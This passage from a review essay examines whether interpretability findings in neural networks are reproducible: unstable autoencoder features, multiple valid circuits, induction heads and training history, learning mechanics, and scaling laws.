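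The theory is a conditional law, and its condition is doubtful because nobody has shown that language models build their representations from atoms. Its guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, although simulations recovered many more. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the internal activations of language models, the source of most catalogues.

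### What the unstable features are

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the internal activations of one layer of GPT-2. They then counted how often each feature from one run appeared in the others. About 52% of the features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%.

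The unstable features matter less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% of the unstable features' descriptions and 32% of the stable ones'.

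Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. They built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run. Although the plane was the same each time, the features they learned for it recurred only about a quarter of the time. Any two different directions in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so many sets of features work nearly equally well, and which set an autoencoder learns depends on the seed.

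In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied a smaller region than the stable ones, and the region learned in one run closely approximated the region learned in another. But the features were much less restricted than in the example. The unstable features effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions, and two unrelated regions of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

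Instability also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older type adds a penalty for total activity to the loss instead of fixing k. On the same layer of GPT-2, with about the same number of active features, only 0.3% of this type's features were unstable, but its reconstructions accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. A researcher can therefore make the catalogue almost fully repeatable by accepting less accurate reconstructions, without changing GPT-2.

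Training the dictionary on too little data is another cause. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for one of Google's Gemma models with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. After 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features have stopped changing with more training.

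More data can't always fix the problem either. In the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, a dictionary trained on a random part of the data will approach the one trained on all of it as the data grow. The first two conditions are fairly harmless. Both runs must have the same goal, and the average loss on the sample must approach the true average. The third is that training finds the best possible dictionary, and the fourth is that there is only one such dictionary, apart from the order of its features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to failures of the third condition, since the loss has many local minima where training can stop. In the case of the plane, the fourth condition fails.

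### Features of a network that has learned nothing

If repeating the procedure takes a lot of computation, a researcher might instead try to recognise genuine features by how well their descriptions predict where they are active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of those models with random weights. For a sample of 100 features per autoencoder, they gave a language model each feature's description and some passages with certain tokens marked, and asked it to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

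In the largest model, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained network. Measures of reconstruction were often similar too. In a further control, every occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers, and the scores fell nearly to chance. But the scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

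Features from a random transformer can get high scores because each word still has its own fixed list of numbers, and random layers preserve much of the difference between one word and another. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that is active on "cat", and the description "the word cat" will be correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the transformer learned in training. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

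The experiment shows that a high average score is poor evidence that a network learned the features in its catalogue. It doesn't show that the features of trained networks are artefacts, or that trained and random networks have the same features. The two kinds of network may score alike because the score misses differences between their features.

Recurrence across training runs is a better test. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a random copy of GPT-2, and there the stable share collapsed, although the descriptions could still score highly. But all the runs in such a test use the same method, so a feature might recur because of something the method always does. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of active features from 32 to 128 in a dictionary of 4,096, 72% of the features matched, compared with 87% when they changed the seed. Some features that recur with a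 new seed evidently don't recur with a new setting. It would help to know whether a completely different method finds the same directions. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) is a partial step, because it doesn't use the usual method. It reports average similarities of 0.66 to 0.77 between runs in seven models, where random directions would give about 0.05, but it too compares only runs of the same method.

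### Too many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem, and it can arise even when the instrument works perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is so small that they could try out every possible circuit. They also tested two algorithms, which reach the answer through different intermediate steps:

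| A | B | A or B | Not both | A only | B only | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", and answers yes if both results are true. The other computes "A only" and "B only", and answers yes if either result is true. To find out which one the network uses, a researcher looks for neurons whose activity represents the intermediate steps, copies that activity from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks that the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 ways between them of assigning their steps to parts of the network.

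Starting from the circuits gave no clearer result. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different parts of the network that each gave the right answer every time on their own. Each part had on average about 536 consistent readings of what its neurons compute, for a total of 45,543. Every network had more than one reading, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in networks with wider layers.

This is a bigger problem for a proposed law than an unstable dictionary is. This network would count as confirming the claim that networks compute exclusive or from "A or B" and "not both", but it would also count as confirming the rival claim. A circuit's recurrence across retrained networks is little evidence for a law if the criteria would also have accepted a different circuit each time.

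The totals exaggerate the problem. A circuit with one superfluous connection counts as a separate circuit, so many of the 45,543 readings must differ only slightly. The task also has only four possible inputs, plus a little noise, so it rules out few explanations. The number of explanations fell when the networks had to compute several logical functions at once, at least up to four. Language models do vastly more, which may narrow the choice further. Méloux and colleagues agree that their networks are toys, but reasonably ask for a demonstration that the problem disappears with size. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

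They also ask whether uniqueness matters. Perhaps an explanation need not be the only one if it predicts what the network will do and how to change it. That is a fair answer for an engineer repairing one network, but it helps much less in deciding whether two networks share a mechanism, because the result may depend on which valid explanation somebody picked for each.

### Circuits with a guarantee

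In large networks nobody can list all the circuits, so researchers use a set of examples to estimate which parts matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that the measured effect of a component varies greatly from one input to the next. This variation affects the results of circuit-finding methods, and the methods add more of their own, so small changes in the examples or settings can lead to very different circuits.

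Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a remedy that works with any method of finding circuits. For a circuit that recognises crocodiles, say, it starts with 50 pictures of crocodiles:

1. Delete each picture with a probability of 60%.
2. Find the circuit with the pictures that are left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each neuron appears.
4. Keep a neuron if the evidence shows that it would appear in more than 95% of such runs, and leave out the rest.

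The result comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, a neuron that passes will still pass after anybody adds, removes or swaps up to r pictures, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

τ is the required share of runs, and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one picture out of 50. For some language tasks, Anani and colleagues set p to 0.99 and reached an r of 50 or more. With 100 prompts per task, each of these runs used about one prompt on average.

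The certified circuits were also smaller, with about half as many neurons as the ordinary ones in an image classifier. When run alone, they classified 95% of pictures correctly, compared with 83% for the ordinary circuits. This measure can overstate accuracy because it tests each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. On one set of especially difficult pictures, the certified circuits scored 94% and the whole network only 7%, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from circuits favouring their own class.

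Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits also agree across random seeds. Those seeds vary the procedure, such as which pictures it deletes, but not the trained network, so the agreement doesn't show whether a retrained network would have the same circuit. It doesn't solve the exclusive-or problem either, since a procedure could return the same one of 85 valid circuits every time. Certification is an improvement because it removes the variation that comes from the choice of examples, but it doesn't remove variation from other sources.

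### How much of the contingency is in the measurement?

When large dictionaries trained on two networks contain different features, the method may account for most of the disagreement. If two autoencoders trained on the same network disagree about more than half of their features, a similar disagreement between two networks needs no further explanation. The method accounts for a much smaller share of the disagreement about common features, small dictionaries and whole regions of activation space. A law about which common features language models learn therefore has a better chance of holding than a law about the complete catalogue. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, would treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

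The method can also produce false agreement between features. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. They suspect this is why other researchers could match features between neighbouring layers so well. McCann's suspiciously similar dictionaries for different Pythia seeds may be another case.

Some of the evidence for contingency doesn't depend on dictionaries. The bracket networks gave different answers to the same sequences, so they differ no matter what method is used to study them. Researchers also found, without using dictionaries, that modular-addition networks use different frequencies and that retrained GPT-2 models have neurons with no match in each other.

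To separate the effects of training from those of the method, researchers could use the design that Xie and colleagues used for proteins. They would train several networks from different seeds, then several autoencoders on each network. Disagreement between autoencoders on the same network would show how much variation comes from the method. Only the additional disagreement between networks, after a correction for rotation, would be evidence that training could have turned out differently.

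## Does the history of training explain what the finished network cannot?

A feature that every method finds may still do nothing useful in the network. It may be left over from an earlier stage of training or be a by-product of something else. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who study only finished networks will struggle to tell these cases apart. She compares them to naturalists before Darwin. For centuries, Europeans believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have the guest. They would have found it hard to see that the bird was being tricked unless they asked how the cuckoo came to behave as it does.

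Saphra calls explanations of this kind just-so stories. She borrows several alternatives from biology:

- A vestigial structure had a function earlier but has lost it, like the human tailbone.
- A dependent structure could form only because another came first, as a complex eye needs light-sensitive cells.
- Competing structures develop at each other's expense, as when an animal with a keen nose has poor sight.
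- A side effect never had a function, as with much of our DNA.

These possibilities complicate the search for laws, because a vestige or a side effect could appear in every training run. "All image classifiers contain such neurons" might then be true and stable without helping to explain how image classifiers work.

Saphra's modest remedy is for researchers to repeat their analysis on several checkpoints, as she and her co-authors did to make sure that one of the two clusters of BERT copies was not just a set of slower runs. She accepts that causal claims need interventions, and that some claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no training history.

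### Neurons that respond to one class

Saphra gives her best example, the class-selective neuron, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). In an image classifier, this kind of neuron responds strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, and weakly to the rest, which seems to be what a classifier needs.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether it is. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

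SI = (m − r)/(m + r)

where m is its average activation for its favourite class and r its average for all the others. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The usual test would be to switch off selective neurons in a finished network. But if several neurons do the same job, switching off one may have no effect. The test also can't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added the average SI to the loss, so that training itself would push selectivity down or up.

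In the ResNet18 network, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Lowering it to 0.12 left accuracy about the same as at the start, and raising it always reduced accuracy. Even the most selective directions in activation space became less selective, so the selectivity had not just moved from single neurons to other directions. Two other networks did not improve, but one of them lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

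Networks may learn selective neurons because these neurons help early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs, or passes through its training pictures. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first epoch, fell over the next few and then settled at a lower level. Removing the selective neurons harmed the network more in the early epochs than later. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in these layers of a finished network are vestiges of early training.

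They then penalised selectivity strongly, starting at different times. The network never reached normal accuracy if the penalty applied from the start, but accuracy hardly suffered if it began one epoch later. The two runs differed only in the first epoch's set-up and still ended differently, a clear case of path dependence. If the penalty applied from the start but ended after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered, so the lasting damage required both the penalty in the first epoch and its continuation.

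A fairly mild penalty on selective neurons improved performance in one network out of three, but a strong penalty from the start does harm. Saphra's summary in Quanta Magazine, that preventing selective neurons improves performance, is simpler than these results. In the last layers, selective neurons matter throughout training. In the early and middle layers, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage, so the selective neurons were never especially important there. Ranadive and colleagues don't know why the early surge helps.

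The two studies also answer different questions. Leavitt and Morcos changed the training and showed that the network could do without most of its selectivity, but they did not track the network over the course of training. That history offers an explanation of why the network becomes selective anyway.

### What an induction head does

Induction heads are the best-studied mechanism in language models, and their training history is the best known. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) illustrates them with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "The Dursleys" appears several times. The model receives the phrase as four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys".

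1. At the first appearance, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "leys" now carries the information "comes after urs".
2. Later, the text reaches "The", "D", "urs" again. The induction head compares the current token, "urs", with these records and finds the match at "leys".
3. The head copies "leys" forward, which raises the probability that the model will predict it next.

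The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so researchers can test for it by repeating a random sequence. They check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and whether the head makes the model more likely to predict that token. The rule also causes mistakes. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models with induction heads are worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

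Olsson and colleagues followed such heads through the training of 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as

score = (loss at the 50th token) − (loss at the 500th token)

The score was below 0.15 at first, then rose to about 0.4 in a narrow window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and hardly changed afterwards. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss briefly fell faster. Models with one layer formed no induction heads and improved little, as expected, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

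The most persuasive experiment changed that requirement. Each position in the text has a key, a list of numbers that determines which heads attend to it. Olsson and colleagues mixed each key with the one before it:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether induction heads drive in-context learning by changing the architecture so that they could form more easily. Induction heads match on the previous token, which normally takes two layers. The change mixed each token's attention key with the previous token's key, in a proportion learned during training, so that a single layer could do the matching. As predicted, one-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. A law needs this sort of evidence, in which an intervention changes the outcome as predicted.

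The date of the onset is also predictable, although it isn't a fixed number of tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of stretches of text per training step) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each stretch). They fitted this equation to the number of tokens at which induction heads begin to form:

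N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is about 46 million for batches of 16 stretches of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million for Pythia's batches of 1,024 stretches of 2,048 tokens. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. Retraining six of the set-ups with two more seeds gave similar formation times. The equation was fitted to data rather than derived, and it applies only to text with enough repetition. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

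### A coincidence in time

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models, though they said the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They suggested that induction heads may form when a model learns to combine its layers, which would make other mechanisms possible at the same time.

Later work has weakened the link, partly by separating two meanings of "in-context learning". One is the score above. The other is few-shot learning, where the prompt gives examples of a task, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model should answer "Cairo". Copying can't produce that answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

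*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models. The output of a function-vector head represents the task itself. Adding it to the activations can make a model name capitals even when the examples in the prompt are useless. Some heads score fairly high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind in place. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads harmed few-shot learning about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads harmed it a great deal. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt take this change with size as evidence against strong versions of universality.

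Some evidence points the other way. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites an experiment by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a few induction heads reduced the gain from examples by up to 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that do both jobs, but induction may still matter more for abstract patterns than for naming capitals.

The checkpoints showed how heads changed during training, which the finished models could not. In Pythia, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their new function developed. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction. Labels assigned at step 2,000 would therefore have been wrong for many of these heads in the finished model. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture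 that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which would make that mechanism a dependent structure in Saphra's sense.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this kind of dependence in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained one model with a billion weights in the ordinary way and another with a loss that ignored every token induction could have predicted, such as the second "leys". This removed 32% of the tokens from the loss. In the second model, the abrupt onset disappeared. Only one of its 128 heads ever became a strong matcher, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by two-thirds. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

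The changed model still learned from examples, starting at about the same time as the ordinary model. Across 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers made sure that no example contained the right answer, the changed model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. The main comparison had only one seed for each model, although two further seeds showed similar trends. The sudden onset of induction is therefore not necessary for learning from examples, but some induction may be, since a few weak induction heads survived in the changed model.

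Saphra says in Quanta Magazine that if a structure is responsible for a function, the two might be expected to arise together. Induction heads show how weak such evidence from timing can be. The heads and the in-context learning score rose together in dozens of models because much ordinary text repeats itself, and a model that learns to copy improves on all the repeated text at once. This timing misled people about few-shot learning. Correcting the mistake took better experiments on finished models and a change to the training itself, so watching a network develop can't replace intervening.

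### Changing when syntax develops

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained versions of BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". This syntactic attention developed abruptly in all three training runs, each with a different random seed. Soon afterwards, the models began to do better on a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair.

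There was a reason to doubt that the first development caused the second. Across seeds, models with more syntactic attention were no better at language. It could have been a spandrel, a biologists' term for a trait that looks important but arose as a side effect of something else. (The human chin may be one.) Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically related words. These are the averages after 100,000 steps:

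| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, but the table supports a weaker claim. Guessing would score 50%, and the models trained with the penalty throughout kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. The penalty also blocks an obvious source of information about grammar while it is applied, so the result doesn't show that missing a stage of development did the harm.

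The temporary penalties are better evidence about history. When the penalty ended early, syntactic attention arrived sooner and rose more sharply than in ordinary training. When it lasted well beyond 6,000 steps, the models had already begun to develop another strategy, apparently one that depends less on how close words are, and the sudden rise in syntactic attention never followed. The worst time to end the penalty was in the middle of this other change. The small advantage of a brief penalty disappeared with longer training, but the effect of a long penalty shows that a mechanism can depend on what happened during a particular period of training.

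### Similar development, different heads

If early events can have such effects, it is surprising how alike separate runs can look. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four seeds of a tiny language model with two layers of eight heads. They borrowed a method from embryologists, who group cells by which genes are active in them. In place of cells, Wang and colleagues used tokens in their contexts, and in place of gene activity they used susceptibilities. To measure one, they vary the weights of a single head slightly, many times, and compare the effect on the model's overall loss with the effect on one token:

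susceptibility = −covariance(change in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss)

A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction. Each token gets 16 values, one per head, and a program turns these into a position on a flat map.

The map looks like a long, thin animal, which Wang and colleagues call the rainbow serpent. In all four seeds, tokens of the same kind, such as numbers, word endings and repeated sequences, ended up in similar parts of the map. The serpent's body thickened as the induction circuit formed, but the heads that performed induction differed from seed to seed. Wang and colleagues conclude that each head's role is contingent, while the overall organisation is to some degree universal.

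The similarity is suggestive, but it was judged largely by eye. A single direction, which measures whether the heads on the whole favour or oppose a token, accounts for 95% of the variation, so the maps were likely to be long and thin whatever else the models had learned. The grouping by kind of token is more informative, because it was almost absent early in training and so can't come from the text alone. Some of it may still depend on the shared tokenizer. For example, the map has a "fin" made of long runs of spaces, which another tokenizer might not produce.

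Earlier training can leave more of a trace in a network's structure than in its performance. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compared models that had already had a round of training on natural language with models that started from random weights. After 10 million words of further training, the previously trained models had 45% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error). After 300 million words, the difference was 1%. Transplanting a single induction circuit into a model with random weights gave about 80% of the full benefit after 30 million words. The earlier circuit also determined where later induction heads formed. The plant viruses that Bedhomme and colleagues studied likewise kept more of their history in their genomes than in their performance.

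### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, want the whole field to work more like this. They object to the habit of waiting until a model misbehaves and then patching it, which they compare to film-makers' promise to "fix it in post". For example, when OpenAI's image generator drew mostly white men as chief executives, the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, but the model remained biased.

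They propose to judge a science of AI by three abilities, each harder than the last. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model from its training set-up, to intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Their example of prediction comes from Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and inferred that a moth with an equally long tongue must exist. Biologists found the moth over four decades later.

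By this standard, research on induction heads has reached the first stage, with the equation for their onset, and Şahin and colleagues have begun the second. Biderman and colleagues warn that these abilities are only signs of understanding, since a fitted curve can predict without explaining. As an example of better practice, they cite researchers who predicted from an account of training that models would more readily memorise text they saw late. The first test found no such effect, but later tests with better methods found it.

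They answer four opposing views:

- Engineering is enough, because systems keep improving without theory. They reply that such progress is real but fragile, since a fix that works at one scale may fail at the next.
- Networks are too complex, or training too random, for theory. They reply that thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with random processes by using statistics.
- AI systems can do the research, whether or not people understand the results. They reply that this would replace one black box with another.
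- Safety can't wait for theory. They agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but think that many failures keep returning because nobody has dealt with their causes.

The reply about automation is the least convincing. It works against an automated search that only produces better models, but an AI system could also discover a law and state it in a form that people can check. The reply about randomness bears most directly on contingency, but it leaves open what the statistical laws would describe. Thermodynamics describes aggregate quantities such as pressure, whereas interpretability researchers usually want to understand one particular network.

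### Laws about mechanisms, or only about how often they form?

Suppose training follows laws completely and only the random seed varies. The laws then assign a probability to every possible outcome. If nearly all the probability falls on one mechanism, researchers can state a law about that mechanism. If the probability is spread over several, they can only say how often each forms.

Induction heads seem close to the first case. Given two layers and text with enough repetition, they have formed in nearly every reported run, at a roughly predictable time. The evidence about BERT's syntactic attention is much thinner, because Chen and colleagues trained only three seeds of each version. The bracket networks are an example of the second case, because the same set-up led some to one rule and some to another.

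One mechanism can belong to both cases, depending on what the law is meant to predict. In the tiny model that Wang and colleagues describe, two of the eight heads in the second layer perform induction. Before training, the eight heads differ only in their random weights, and renumbering them doesn't change the network. Over many seeds, each head must therefore become an induction head equally often, and if there are always two, each has a one in four chance. We can derive this frequency without training any networks, but a law that leaves out the starting weights can't predict more accurately which heads will perform induction.

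A law that includes a network's random starting weights might explain what the finished network cannot. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, where it already contained information about previous tokens, and put it into the same model at its random start. Some later heads immediately began to match repeated tokens slightly better, with the top score rising from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that stood out were also among the top five matchers at the end of training. Random weights seem to give some heads a small lead, as they do for the waves in modular-addition networks. Nobody has yet shown how reliably the head with the largest lead at the start becomes an induction head, but if this rule holds, it would be a law about mechanisms. Unlike a statement about seed 7, it would apply to every seed, because researchers can measure that lead in any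 network before training.

Because of path dependence, the conditions of such laws may have to mention timing. "ResNet-50 reaches normal accuracy under a strong penalty on selectivity" is true only if the penalty starts after the first epoch. Most of these conditions hold in ordinary training, so researchers can usually leave them out, as physicists do when they state Fourier's law. The conditions matter when somebody changes the training procedure, as companies that build large models often do.

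If nothing measurable at the start of training predicts which rule a network will learn, researchers may only be able to report how often networks learn each rule. Those frequencies are useful to someone choosing a training set-up. But someone who already has a network, and knows that 60% of such runs learn a certain rule, still has to look inside to see which rule this one learned.

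## Which laws of deep learning exist, and do they reach the mechanisms?

Two training runs that end with different circuits can reach almost the same loss, and engineers can often predict that loss before training begins. Simon and colleagues see regularities like this as the beginnings of a mathematical theory of deep learning. They call it learning mechanics because the gradient moves the weights during training, much as forces move objects. This leaves open whether such a theory would help us understand circuits.

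### A physics to go with the biology

Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning that starts from the rule by which training changes the weights, makes numerical predictions that an experiment could refute, and specifies where it stops working. They don't want it to cover every detail, because a theory as detailed as the network itself would not be much use.

Much of their evidence comes from simplified models. Physicists derive the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, for infinitely many particles, yet it describes real gases well. Theorists similarly study networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, where they can describe the neurons as a population without tracking each one. Many suspect that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, but nobody has stated this idea precisely or proved it.

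Another law describes the training process itself. If engineers double both the step size and the batch size and take half as many steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. A related result gives a rule for adjusting the step size as layers get wider, so engineers can tune it on a small network and then use it on a large one.

Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one, and this is an obvious reason for doubt. Simon and colleagues reply that the large networks most worth explaining are recent, that far more people now study them, and that other sciences also took decades. Even if language models are too complicated to derive from first principles, a theory of one part of training, such as the step size, can still be useful. Some critics would prefer a theory of data. Simon and colleagues want one too, because both the structure of the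 data and how a network learns it need explaining.

They also consider whether AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They expect human experts to stay involved, which is a guess about AI progress. They also argue that even if AI systems discover the theory first, human oversight of AI would still require a theory that people can understand.

The objection most relevant to interpretability is that equations about weights are too fine-grained to explain a model's behaviour, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues agree that one level isn't enough. They add a third level to their comparison with physics and biology, a psychology of deep learning that covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Interpretability would sit in the middle and connect the other two. Simon and colleagues hope learning mechanics will establish when interpretability's assumptions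 hold, for example that features are directions or that a circuit occupies only a small part of a network. This is still mostly a hope, because meaningful categories are hard to put into equations. For example, engineers train networks to tell cats from dogs because nobody can write down a formula for the difference.

Some physicists want to find something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. They think the biological approach complicates matters, since researchers who apply sparse autoencoders to a network end up with millions of features to name. But the details may be important. If a one-sentence rhyme can get around a model's safety training, a quantity that averages over millions of weights probably won't reveal the weakness. The contrast between physics and biology is also easy to exaggerate, because physicists study abrupt changes such as freezing, and some biologists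 use methods from statistical physics.

### How loss falls as networks grow

Within a family of similar networks, the final loss depends in a simple way on the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. For size, the relation is

L(N) = L∞ + A × N^(−α)

N is the number of weights, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the network became, because nothing can predict text perfectly. The rest is avoidable and follows a power law, meaning that it shrinks by the same factor every time N grows tenfold. If α is 0.1, a network ten times larger has 79% as much avoidable loss, and one a hundred times larger has 63%.

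This scaling law meets the definition of a law better than most findings about circuits do. It covers networks that nobody has trained yet, and it predicts what would happen if engineers changed the size. It is also useful in practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. (Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, was the first author of a well-known 2020 study of scaling laws.)

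Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists used long before anyone could explain them. Nobody can yet derive α for a realistic network. The fitted values don't seem to be the simple fractions that would hint at an elementary explanation. Researchers have proposed that α comes from the geometry of the data, from superposition or from how often different skills are useful, but it may also depend on the architecture and the optimizer. Until researchers know what sets α, they can't predict which changes will alter it, so they have to test the law's stability, in Mitchell's sense, case by case.

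### Does a scaling law outlast its recipe?

A training recipe is the combination of architecture, data, optimizer and settings that engineers use to train a model. Companies keep changing their recipes, so a law that held only for one recipe would soon be out of date.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company keeps out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

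A scaling law with steady growth in computation predicts the opposite. Suppose the avoidable loss E depends on the computation C as

E = B × C^(−α)

where B and α are again fitted constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, E shrinks by the same percentage every year. The same percentage of a smaller number is a smaller amount, so the yearly drop should slowly get smaller. For computation alone to make the loss fall seven times as fast, its growth would have to speed up enormously. If it had been tripling every year, it would have to start growing by a factor of about 2,400 a year.

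But computation may not have been growing steadily. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computing power it could not use before. On this account, the slow years were the unusual ones. gw doesn't claim to know this, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. The losses fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although almost three years separate them.

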